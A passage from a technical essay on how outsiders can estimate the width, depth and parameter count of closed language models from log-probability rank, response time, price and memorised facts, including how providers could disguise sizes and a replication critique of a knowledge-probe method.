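Carlini and colleagues assumed that the noise stays the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt. In that case, repeats return the same error, so averaging them doesn't help and the tester has to collect a larger matrix. If the noise is new each time, averaging 100 repeats reduces it tenfold, but the 4.6 million calls needed to measure a width of 4,096 through logit bias would become 460 million.

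A larger matrix helps because the true singular values grow faster than the noise. Once the numbers of prompts and tokens are both well above the width, doubling both roughly doubles the true singular values but raises the noise edge by only 41%. Four times as many calls therefore improve the ratio of true singular values to the edge by a factor of 1.41. Averaging four repeats of each call would double that ratio if the noise were new each time. The number of tokens can't exceed the vocabulary size, so a provider that fixes its noise for each prompt can hide weak dimensions even from a tester with a large budget.

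### Output layers without the usual limit

In some designs, the rank of the outputs says little about the width, even if the provider is completely honest.

Byte-level models read and write single bytes instead of word fragments. A byte has 256 possible values, so each logit vector has only 256 entries, plus a few for special tokens. If the model's width is 4,096, the rank of the collected logit vectors still can't go much above 256, and a tester who mistook the rank for the width would conclude that the developer had overstated the width sixteenfold. Finlayson and colleagues cite ByT5, MegaByte and MambaByte, published between 2021 and 2024, as byte-level designs that perform well. They consider switching to such a design the most expensive defence for a provider because it means training a new model.

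**Capped logits.** A model may limit its logits to a range from −c to c by replacing each logit z with

c · tanh(z/c)

Google's Gemma 2 models from 2024 cap their final logits smoothly at ±30 by replacing each logit z with 30·tanh(z/30). A logit of 3 becomes 2.99, one of 10 becomes 9.65 and one of 25 becomes 20.5. Without the cap, the logit vectors lie in a space with at most d dimensions, where d is the model's hidden size. The cap bends this space into a curved surface that can span many more than d dimensions. As a result, the estimate of d comes out too high, or the drop in singular values that reveals d becomes blurred. Averaging repeated queries doesn't help because the distortion is the same each time.

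A tester who knows c can reverse the cap, but only with the actual capped logits. Log probabilities leave out a constant that all logits for a prompt share. The tester needs that constant to reverse the cap, although an ordinary width measurement works without it. Chen and Gong's method of recovering it from floating-point rounding would be useful here, provided the service adds the logit bias after the cap.

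Yang and colleagues proposed **mixtures of softmaxes** in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2018). The model computes several hidden states for the same position, turns each into a full set of probabilities and takes a weighted average.

A model with a width of 1, three tokens and an output matrix with entries 1, 0 and −1 shows the effect. With an ordinary softmax, the centred log probabilities are always a multiple of (1, 0, −1). Suppose instead that the model equally averages the probabilities from hidden states of 2 and −2. The averaged probabilities are 0.441, 0.117 and 0.441, and the centred log probabilities are (0.44, −0.88, 0.44). These are not a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so the outputs span two dimensions even though the width is 1.

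A mixture of experts doesn't have this effect, because each token still depends on a single final hidden state.

**Non-linear output layers.** Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the output layer into two matrices with a non-linear function between them. To remove the limit on rank completely, the vector between the matrices must be longer than the vocabulary. With Llama 3 8B's vocabulary, the second matrix alone would have more than 16 billion parameters, twice as many as the whole model. A shorter vector would need fewer parameters, but the rank test would tend to measure that vector's length.

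Outsiders can't easily tell which closed models use such designs. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, gives no details of the architecture, as Carlini and colleagues note. The five OpenAI models they measured in early 2024 probably had ordinary output layers, since the readings matched the true widths, but this is weak evidence about the models OpenAI sells now.

### False dimensions

Carlini and colleagues also showed that a provider can make a model look wider than it is. In the original GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, the singular values drop near that number. After the researchers altered the model, the singular values dropped at 1,024. They designed the alteration not to materially affect the model's predictions, and it needs no retraining.

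An outsider who believed the altered reading would overestimate the model's size. A model with a width of 1,024 has 78% more parameters in its layers than one with a width of 768 and the same depth and proportions.

Making a wide model look narrow is harder, because the provider has to remove real dimensions from the outputs. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the smallest possible total squared change to the outputs is the sum of the squared singular values removed. Removing the 11 dimensions that GPT-2 Small barely uses would hardly change its outputs. Making a model with a width of 8,192 look like one of 4,096 means removing half its dimensions, which would probably make its predictions noticeably worse. The provider could add noise instead, but that tends to blur the drop in singular values rather than move it to a chosen place.

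When the reading equals the stated width, the strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether the provider would gain by understating or overstating the width. If the provider would gain only by understating it, a sharp drop at the stated value is good evidence, because faking it would have required damaging the model. The same drop is weak evidence if the provider would gain by overstating the width. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the alteration on only one small model, but the algebra behind it doesn't depend on the model's size.

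### An imprecise provider and a misleading one

A provider whose outputs are imprecise but not deliberately altered has no reason to prefer one wrong answer to another. A tester can usually detect its errors by repeating queries or adding prompts. The provider can help by stating how it rounds, whether it caps logits and how many models answer requests, and by giving the tester access to a single copy with fixed settings.

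A misleading provider can choose an alteration that passes the tests it expects. It may also recognise a width measurement, since few customers send thousands of meaningless prompts, and alter only the replies to those prompts. Error rates measured on unaltered open models therefore apply only to honest providers, and they don't show how often the test would catch a misleading one, however many models are tested.

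Several cross-checks make deception harder:

- **Repeated queries.** A tester can send the same prompts from different accounts on different days. Any part of the output that changes between identical queries contains no information about the prompt, so a dimension that consists only of such changes is suspect. The provider can avoid this by making the alteration repeatable.
- **Usefulness for prediction.** The tester can collect complete vectors for ordinary text, rebuild them from only the strongest dimensions and see how well they predict the actual next word. If a model appears to have 1,024 dimensions but the last 256 don't improve its predictions, they may be false. Honest models also have barely used dimensions, so a tester would first have to find out how many are normal, but 256 would be far more than GPT-2 Small's 11.
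- **Sampled tokens.** If the provider alters only the reported probabilities, they no longer match how often each token appears. Small changes are expensive to detect this way. For a token with a probability of 10%, finding an error of 0.01 in the log probability takes about 800,000 draws at three standard errors.
- **Response time.** False dimensions in the output don't add computation to the layers. Ellis and colleagues calculate depth by dividing a timing measurement by the estimated width, so a width that is a third too high makes the depth look a quarter too low. The tester can compare the result with the stated depth. But for models with at least 3 billion parameters, the depth estimates were off by about 50% on average, so this check would catch only a large exaggeration.
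- **Memorised text.** Nikolić's methods estimate size without using log probabilities, so altering those has no effect on them. Their lower bounds can't refute an overstated width, but a bound far below the size that the width suggests gives the tester a reason to ask for further evidence.

The provider could defeat any one of these checks, but it would have to prepare for all of them because it wouldn't know which ones a tester will use. For example, it could slow its replies to match a false claim about the model's width, but its paying customers would also wait longer.

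## Estimating depth and parameter count from response time and price

Even if a provider withholds or alters its log probabilities, users can still measure its response time and see its prices. Both depend partly on the model's size, because a larger model needs more arithmetic and makes the hardware move more data.

### Two stages with different bottlenecks

A language model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, stores a key vector and a value vector for each token in every layer, and produces the first token of the reply. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, using the stored vectors (the KV cache) to avoid reprocessing the earlier text. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing leaks, explains that the time to first token consists mostly of prefill and any wait in a queue, while the gaps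 between later tokens mostly reflect decode.

During prefill, the chip uses each weight it reads from memory for every token of the prompt, so the time depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic, which grows with prompt length at a rate that depends on the model's depth and width. During decode, the chip rereads the weights for every new token and does little arithmetic with each one, so the speed depends mainly on how many weights it reads and how many bytes each one occupies. Prefill time is therefore better evidence of a model's depth and width, while decode speed is better evidence of its parameter count.

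### From the first token to the number of layers

The timing half of NightVision uses prefill. Ellis and colleagues model the time to first token for a prompt of ℓ tokens as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

Attention compares each token of the prompt with the others, so the number of comparisons grows with ℓ². Each comparison takes a number of multiplications proportional to d, and all L layers repeat the work. The constant β is the time per unit of this work, and α is a fixed delay.

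The formula omits the model's other matrix multiplications, whose cost grows only in proportion to ℓ but dominates when prompts are short. Ellis and colleagues estimate the prompt length at which attention catches up as 0.6 × (d + d_kv + 1.5 d_ffn), where d_kv is the combined length of a token's key vectors and d_ffn is the length of the feed-forward vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is about 16,000 tokens. The procedure therefore needs long prompts:

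1. Run open models with known depth and width, and send each one prompts of 24 different lengths, asking for a single token in reply.
2. Repeat each prompt 100 times, average the times without the extremes, and subtract the time for a one-token prompt.
3. Discard 12 of the lengths, including those too short for attention to dominate, and fit β and α to all the open models together by linear regression.
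4. Time the target model in the same way, find how steeply its delay rises with ℓ², and divide that slope by βd to get L.
5. Put d and L into the formula for the parameter count.

Suppose the fit gives β = 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and the target takes 0.66 seconds longer to answer a prompt of 30,000 tokens than one of 20,000. The difference in ℓ² is 5 × 10⁸, so L × d is 0.66 / (10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10⁸) = 132,000. If the width is 4,096, the model has about 32 layers.

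Timing alone gives only the product L × d, so the tester has to estimate the width another way, such as by common-set prompting. If that estimate is 40% too low, the same timing measurement implies 54 layers instead of 32. The layers' parameter count is proportional to L × d², which is the measured product times the width, so the estimated count is also 40% too low.

### How far off the estimates are

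Ellis and colleagues report two sets of average errors, one using the true width and the other using their own estimate of the width.

| Width | Error in width | Error in depth | Error in parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, models of 3 billion parameters or more | none | about 50% | about 50% |
| Estimated from log probabilities | about 40% | about 25% | about 65% |

Depth estimates are unexpectedly better when the tester knows less, but the two rows probably cover different models. Ellis and colleagues give the size of the smallest model behind the second row as 2 billion parameters in one place, 3 billion in another and 4 billion in a third. The 25% figure is therefore not evidence that a poor width estimate is harmless.

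For depth, a fixed guess would have done better than either. The validation list includes 19 models with at least 3 billion parameters, and 16 of these have between 28 and 40 layers. Guessing 32 layers for all 19 would give an average error of 17%. The timing measurement might still identify a model of very unusual depth, but the experiment can't show how well it would do so because no model on the list has more than 48 layers.

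The errors for some models were much smaller than average. With the width known, the errors in depth and parameter count were about 16% and 14% for Qwen2.5 7B, 20% and 18% for OLMo 3 7B, and 35% and 30% for Qwen3 8B. The estimates for two Granite 3.0 models were poor because these models accept at most 4,096 tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that is less than a third of the length at which attention takes as much computation as the rest of the model.

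For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors were often over 100%. Ellis and colleagues think that prefill doesn't dominate the delay in such small models, so fixed overhead masks the part that depends on depth.

The timing half of the method uses 10 million tokens, which would cost $10 at $1 per million. Using more tokens hardly improves its accuracy on larger models, so the remaining error must come mostly from differences between models and systems that the formula leaves out.

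The Qwen 3.5 family shows how large such a difference can be. Its delays rise with a different slope from the other models' because some of its layers replace ordinary attention with a method whose computation grows only in proportion to ℓ. These layers barely contribute to the ℓ² term. If only a quarter of a model's layers used ordinary attention, a tester who didn't know this could estimate its depth at a quarter of the true value. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying the model's family first and fitting a separate slope for each family, but a closed model may belong to no known family.

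### From depth to parameters, and the problem of experts

The last step also requires the ratios of key-value heads to query heads and of feed-forward length to width. Ellis and colleagues used the true ratios wherever they had them, and they assumed that the vocabulary size was known. The vocabulary size usually changes the result by less than 2%, but the ratios can matter more. Their errors in parameter count are therefore somewhat smaller than they would be for a secret model.

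The error is worse for mixture-of-experts models. As with Mixtral, the formula greatly underestimates the total parameter count even when the width and depth are exactly right. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, assuming Llama 3 8B's proportions, it gives 3.2 billion parameters instead of 30.5 billion. This is close to the model's 3.4 billion active parameters only by coincidence.

Ellis and colleagues ran each of their mixture-of-experts models on a single chip, and they say they have not tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts deployments or in varied serving environments. Large commercial models of this kind usually have their experts spread over many chips, which must exchange data in every layer.

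### Moving the method to someone else's hardware

The constant β depends on the chips and software, so a value fitted on the tester's machine doesn't apply to a provider's. Ellis and colleagues correct for this by timing a group of models on each system, comparing how steeply delay rises on the two, and scaling β by the ratio. With this correction, the average error between two NVIDIA chips, the H200 and the older A100, stayed at about 50%.

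The correction assumes that the two systems differ only by a constant factor and that the models on the provider's system are about as deep as the tester's reference models. If they were twice as deep, the scale factor would absorb the difference and every depth estimate would be half the true value. The tester also needs to know or estimate the widths of several models that run on the provider's system.

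A better test is possible when a developer publishes the architectures of two of its models. If both models run on the same hardware and software, β cancels, and the ratio of their slopes should equal the ratio of their L × d. A large discrepancy would suggest that at least one of the published architectures is wrong, or that the provider serves the two models differently.

A commercial service adds delays that the experiment avoided by sending one request at a time. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and their hosts, reports that the first token from Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning switched off took 0.88 seconds to arrive from Google, 0.94 from Anthropic, 1.51 from Amazon and 1.67 from Microsoft Azure. A constant delay would do no harm because it only changes α, but a queue that treats long prompts differently from short ones would change the slope.

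Caching is easier to deal with. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a paper on what outsiders can infer from encrypted model traffic, lists cache sharing as one reason response times depend on the text. A service that has just processed a prompt can reuse the stored vectors and skip most of the prefill, so repeating the prompt 100 times could make a deep model look shallow. The tester can prevent this by starting each prompt with a different random string.

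### The limit that memory bandwidth sets

For decode, the starting point is a limit. To generate a token, the chip has to move every weight that the token uses from memory to its arithmetic units. If the model uses N weights of p bytes each and the memory delivers B bytes per second, this takes at least pN/B seconds. A model that generates r tokens per second must therefore satisfy

N ≤ B / (p × r)

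NVIDIA's H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second. If a model with 8-bit weights (one byte each) runs on one H100 and generates 50 tokens per second, it can use at most 3.3 × 10¹² / 50 = 66 billion parameters per token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that chips sustain only 75% of their nominal bandwidth, which would lower the limit to about 50 billion.

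The customer doesn't know how many chips share the work. Eight H100s can each read an eighth of the weights at the same time, which raises the limit from 66 to 528 billion. But the chips must also combine their results several times in every layer, and this takes longer as their number grows. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the time per token on G chips is

t = L × 4 × 2 µs × (√G − 1) + pN / (G × B)

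Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and, with 16-bit weights, runs fastest on 26 H100s. Each token takes about 2.6 milliseconds for communication and 1.6 milliseconds for reading weights, which limits the speed to 234 tokens per second. Adding more chips would slow the model down.

This gives a ceiling on speed even for a tester who doesn't know the number of chips. Erdil calculates ceilings of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, 148 for GPT-3 and 86 for PaLM 540B, a dense Google model. If a provider claimed to serve a dense 540-billion-parameter model on H100s and delivered 300 tokens per second, the claim would be hard to believe. But a slow reply wouldn't support the claim, because a provider can serve a small model slowly. Speed can refute an overstated size but not an understated one, so it complements the rank test and the lower bounds from memorised text.

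Erdil also derives a rule of thumb from the model. If larger dense models gain depth at the usual rate, their top speed is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the parameter count. With a baseline of 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both predictions agree with the speeds that leading hosts reached on NVIDIA chips.

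Solving the rule for size gives a size proportional to 1/r², so a small percentage error in speed roughly doubles in the size estimate. A model that runs 20% slower than it could looks 56% larger than it is.

### What batching, speculative decoding and quantisation do to the limit

**Batching.** Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, so that each weight they read is used for all of them. Batching does not slow individual replies until the batch exceeds a certain size, which Erdil puts at pC/(2B), where C is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can perform per second. For an H100 with 16-bit weights, this is about 300 requests. With larger batches, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so each reply slows down. The upper limit on N still holds, but the true size may be far below it.

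For mixture-of-experts models, batching also changes which parameters the limit applies to. Each request uses only a few experts, but different requests use different ones, and the chips have to read every expert that anyone in the batch needs. If each request uses one in s of the experts at random, a batch of b requests needs on average a share of

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of them. Mixtral 8x7B uses two of its eight experts per token, so s is 4. A single request reads 12.9 billion parameters, the active count. A batch of ten reads 94% of the experts, or about 44 of the model's 46.7 billion parameters. The time to first token does depend on active parameters, but on a busy service, decode speed depends on something close to the total. Since the tester doesn't know the batch size, the limit is safe only as a bound on active parameters.

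In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that agree closely enough with its own probabilities. The method doesn't change the distribution of the text, so the replies don't reveal its use. But each reading of the large model's weights now yields several tokens, so the original limit on parameter count no longer holds. With drafts of four tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, one pass yields 2.95 tokens on average, which raises the limit in the H100 example from 66 billion parameters to 195 billion.

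Quantisation lowers p by storing weights in fewer bits. At 50 tokens per second, the same H100 allows 33 billion parameters at 16 bits per weight and 132 billion at 4 bits.

The table applies the inverse-square rule to speeds Erdil calculated for H100s, with each model set up for a good balance of speed and cost. The last column gives the size a tester would infer if they assumed the higher speed came from an unmodified model.

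| Model and change | Speed before and after (tokens per second) | True size (billions) | Inferred size (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, speculative decoding | 69 and 95 | 70 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, speculative decoding | 35 and 71 | 405 | 98 |
| Llama 3 70B, 4-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 83 and 122 | 70 | 32 |

All three changes make a model look smaller than it is, by factors of about two to four. A tester may be able to detect speculative decoding, because a small model's drafts are more often right when the text is predictable. If a service writes a familiar list much faster than random digits, it is probably using speculative decoding. Comparing how long it takes to produce long replies is more reliable than comparing gaps between tokens, since some services send tokens in bundles.

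Long contexts have the opposite effect. With a 100,000-token context, the chips running Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, must read 36 gigabytes of KV cache per request to generate each new token. Once a batch contains more than seven such requests, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. Speed tests should therefore use short prompts.

The results also depend on the chip. Groq, which designs its own processors, serves models two to three times as fast as the fastest host using NVIDIA chips. A tester who assumed Groq used NVIDIA chips would estimate the models it serves at a quarter to a ninth of their true size.

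### Sizes inferred from speed and price

In 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis used decode speed to argue that GPT-4 was a sparse model, such as a mixture of experts. It calculated that eight H100s could not serve a dense model with a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4, which SemiAnalysis described as even larger, at human reading speed on older chips and at a low price.

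The bandwidth limit supports the calculation at 16 and 8 bits, the precisions in common use at the time, but not at 4 bits. Eight H100s can read 792 gigabytes in the time available for each token. A dense trillion-parameter model would require them to read 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits, 1,000 at 8 bits and 500 at 4 bits. The argument also takes the total size as given and tests only whether a dense model of that size could run so fast, which is easier than estimating the size.

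In the Epoch AI article *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated the unknown size of GPT-4o from its speed and price. OpenAI was then serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most about 55 tokens per second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil calculated the cost of serving scaled-down versions of GPT-4 at various speeds on H200 chips at $3 an hour. A model about an eighth the size of GPT-4 fitted best, so Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion total parameters, but warned that this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

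That margin may be too narrow, because the estimate starts from 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI had not confirmed. It also depends on OpenAI's markup over its costs. The markup's effect is clearer for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a very efficient provider might break even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. He estimated that Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters mainly by assuming that Anthropic made a considerable profit, though he also considered how little the model slowed down on long prompts.

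Speed can also vary for the same named model. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) gives 51 tokens per second for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, perhaps for a different version. Under the inverse-square rule, this speed gives a size estimate for GPT-4o four to nine times as large as the estimate from Erdil's range.

### Few chances to check

A table by Microsoft researchers also lists GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters. The post *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reports that, according to a note under the table, its sizes are estimates from public articles. The table is therefore not independent evidence for the figure, even though Microsoft is close to OpenAI, and it may have drawn on the same speculation.

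A commenter on an online forum tentatively estimated that Grok 4 has 1 to 2 trillion parameters, based on how much memory the servers for such a model would have. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts Grok 4 at about 3 trillion. If Musk's figure is right, the commenter's estimate was too low by a factor of 1.5 to 3, but nobody outside the company has verified his figure. One case can't establish an error rate, and this estimate was based on memory capacity rather than speed or price.

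### What a price can rule out

Price is weaker evidence than speed because it includes a markup that the provider can set. Erdil calculates that a fully used H100, rented at $2 an hour, could process a million tokens with Llama 3 70B for about $0.11. During decode, providers use only about 17% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, which raises the cost to about $0.65. At that rate, GPT-4o's price of $10 per million tokens would cover the cost of running a model with 1.1 trillion active parameters. The estimate would fall to 540 billion if OpenAI charged twice its costs, and to 220 billion if it charged five times its costs.

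The markup on a closed model can't be inferred from the markup on open ones. Erdil found that the fastest hosts of Llama 3 charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips, but those hosts compete to sell the same model, while the developer of a closed model has no such rivals. Even among open models, price is only loosely related to size. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared listed prices with parameter counts for a selection of large models and found that neither the total nor the active count determined the price. Hosts tended to charge about as much as the model's own developer, although their speeds varied widely. Artificial Analysis likewise lists the same average price for Claude Opus 4.5 on all four services.

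Prices also go out of date. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten per year for frontier models, and attributes the fall to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Smaller models can explain only part of the fall, so a tester who calibrated on last year's prices would tend to underestimate the size of this year's models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) describes as much cheaper than the previous Opus. The new model might have been smaller, but cheaper chips or a lower markup could also explain the cut.

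A very low price can still count against a stated size. By Erdil's figures, generating a million tokens with a dense trillion-parameter model costs at least $1.60 on H100s at 16 bits, or about $0.80 at 8 bits, even if the chips are never idle. A developer that claimed such a model and charged $0.20 per million tokens would be selling at a loss, using much cheaper hardware, or overstating the number of active parameters. The tester couldn't tell which from the price alone, but could ask the developer.

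## Estimating parameter count from what a model has memorised

Response time and price depend on a provider's chips, software and markup as well as on the model. Factual recall avoids these unknowns, because a model without a search tool can answer an obscure factual question only from its parameters or by a lucky guess. Each parameter can store a limited amount of information, so a model that recalls a very large number of unrelated facts must have many parameters.

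### How much a parameter can store

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, builds a method on this limit and cites two measurements of it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and a co-author, working with synthetic facts, found that transformers store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. John Morris and colleagues put the figure at about 3.6 bits for models of the GPT type. (A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

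A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of roughly 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits. If a model knows F facts of b bits each and stores at most c bits per parameter, its parameter count N must satisfy

N ≥ F × b / c

A model with 1 billion parameters can hold at most about 220 million founding years at 2 bits per parameter, or 400 million at 3.6 bits. Li calls such facts incompressible because a model can't work them out from anything else it knows. Better training can make a small model reason as well as an older large one, but the small model still has to memorise when a particular museum opened.

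On its own, however, the storage limit gives only a very low minimum parameter count. Correct answers to 1,400 questions of this kind would show that a model stores at least 12,600 bits, which fit into 6,300 parameters. To estimate the size of a model with billions of parameters, a tester has to treat the questions as a sample of everything the model knows and compare its score with those of models whose size is public. These estimates come from a fitted curve rather than the storage limit, and they can be too high as well as too low.

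### Questions in seven tiers

The first version of Li's test, from April 2026, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly for the two easiest tiers. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 are about the work of computer scientists. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, tier 3 one about the founding year of Hunan Normal University, and tier 7 one about the country where Tadekho Hill is.

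Six "landmark" models define the tiers, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B at the bottom to Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark had answered them correctly and a larger one had not, which usually means the question is ambiguous.

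Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. In the first version, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. An answer that named a researcher's field but no work, institution or co-author earned half a point. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

Within a tier, accuracy rises with model size along an S-shaped curve:

T_i(N) = L_i / (1 + exp(−k_i (log N − m_i)))

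L_i is the highest accuracy that models reach on tier i, m_i is the value of log N at which accuracy is half of L_i, and k_i sets how steeply the curve rises. The midpoints differ between tiers, and the average of the seven curves is nearly linear in log N.

### From a score to a parameter count

The first version fitted that line to 89 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With A for the score and N in billions of parameters, it is

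A = 0.147 × log₁₀ N + 0.132

A tenfold increase in size adds 0.147 to the score. Size accounts for about 92% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.917). The 90% prediction interval runs from a third of the estimated size to three times that size.

To estimate the size of a closed model, a tester solves the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

A score of 0.71 gives an estimate of about 8.6 trillion parameters and a score of 0.72 gives 10 trillion, so an increase of 0.01 raises the estimate by 17%. On 1,400 questions, that increase is 14 points, or seven answers changed from wrong to right. Both estimates are also far outside the range of the calibration data. On this line, a model the size of the largest open one would score about 0.60.

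### What a replication changed

Two outside researchers re-ran the analysis with the published code. They found that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper said that tier scores could fall below zero.

Suppose a small model answers 2% of tier 6 correctly, refuses 8% and gets 90% wrong. Its tier score should be −0.88. Recording it as zero raises the model's overall score by 0.13, and the same can happen in other hard tiers. Large models make fewer wrong guesses, so they gain less from having negative scores raised to zero. This flattens the line fitted to score against model size, so a high score leads to a larger size estimate.

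The researchers also flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, including about a quarter of those about computer scientists, many of whom share a name with someone else. Removing these questions and the flooring lowered R² to 0.815 and widened the interval factor from 3.0 to 5.7. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The researchers presented the lower figure as evidence that the estimates depend too much on choices of method, not as the right answer.

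The paper's author agreed in a public reply, where he listed estimates for different penalties, with and without flooring, and calibrated on either all open models or only mixtures of experts. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He added that he had produced the paper and code with AI agents in about four days, without outside review.

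The critics still thought the basic idea was sound. One finding also passed all their checks: models of a given size released in early 2026 recalled no more rare facts than models of that size from 2023. If newer models recalled more, a calibration on older models would go out of date, as it does for reasoning benchmarks. Li reports that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about two percentage points a month for models of the same size.

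In the revised data, the corresponding rise in recall is 0.0013 a month (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0033). This is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it could still matter. At the central estimate, a year of progress would make a model look about 27% larger than it is, and at the upper end of the interval, about 84% larger.

### The revised version

In a later version, Li credits the critique and abandons the penalty. Wrong answers now count the same as refusals, no tier score can be negative, and flooring has no effect. The revision also drops 89 defective questions, leaving 1,311, and calibrates on 93 open models. The new line is

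A = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242

with an R² of 0.910 and an interval factor of 3.2. When Li held out each model in turn, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. GPT-5.5 now comes out at 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Li chose to have no penalty because that leaves nothing to tune. This prevents anyone from adjusting the penalty to get a preferred answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. With a penalty of 0.5 and no flooring, the fit to open models is almost as good (R² of 0.905), and the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 2.2 trillion parameters. We can't tell from open models which method is better, because only two calibration models have more than about a trillion parameters.

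Without a penalty, the score also depends heavily on how readily a model guesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the tier 5 questions and scored 0.726 overall. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% of them and scored 0.511. On the revised line, these scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic is unlikely to have made the new model 22 times smaller, so Li treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

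The error rates above leave out some of the worst failures, because Li excluded models that refused excessively or that later training had damaged. The full results have 100 entries for open models of known size, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Some of them show how far off the line can be:

| Model | True total (billions) | Estimated total (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 | 642 |
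| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 356 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | 1,600 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 1,500 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 405 | 22 |

Of the 100 estimates, 16 are off by more than a factor of three, and 13 of those are too low. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a developer has overstated a model's size, while a high score is better, though not conclusive, evidence that the developer has understated it. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the lower end of the interval is about 470 billion parameters, so a tester who relied on that bound would have rejected the true figure of 284 billion.

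### Lower bounds from famous texts

Nikolić measures how well a model continues texts it has almost certainly seen many times, which removes the need for the grader and the penalty. The 37 texts include *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. From each, Nikolić takes 100 fragments at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, and asks the model for the next word. Nikolić sends each fragment with five differently worded instructions and counts the answer as correct if any of the five replies is right. Together with four obscure texts for comparison, this takes 123,000 queries per model.

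The method assumes that different models have seen the famous texts about equally often. Outsiders can't check this directly, but if it is true, models should find the same texts easy. Nikolić tested this on 56 models. The average rank correlation between two models' orderings of the texts by difficulty was 0.91 for the famous texts and 0.43 for the four obscure ones.

Each model ends up with 444 accuracy figures, half of them raw and half with its accuracy on the obscure texts subtracted. Nikolić condenses them into one number, z, by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. For 19 dense open models, the best fit between z and size in billions of parameters is

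N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

with an R² of 0.95. An increase of 1 in z thus multiplies the estimated size by 1.86.

A separate test compares two models. For each text, the tester averages the difference in their accuracy over the six lengths. If neither model has an advantage, each text is equally likely to favour either one, so the tester can flip the signs of these differences at random and see how often the total is at least as large as the real one. With five texts that all favour the same model, only one of the 32 sign combinations gives a total that large, a probability of 3%. Nikolić flips the sign for a whole text instead of for single measurements because a model trained unusually often on one book will do well on it at every length.

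The lower bound is whichever is greater of two numbers:

- half the estimate from the curve, because no held-out dense model came out at more than twice its true size
- the size of the largest dense open model that the target significantly outperforms

### How firm the lower bounds are

Nikolić reports valid lower bounds for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, ranging from 11% to 86% of the listed size. The 86% figure, for WizardLM-2 8x22B, is doubtful because it compares a bound of 151 billion parameters with a listed size of 176 billion, which is just 8 × 22 billion. Multiplying the numbers in such a name overstates the total, as it does for Mixtral 8x7B. Li lists Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B at 141 billion. If WizardLM-2 has the same architecture, as its name suggests, its bound is too high and one of the 16 fails. With one failure in 16, the error rate could be as high as 26% at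 95% confidence.

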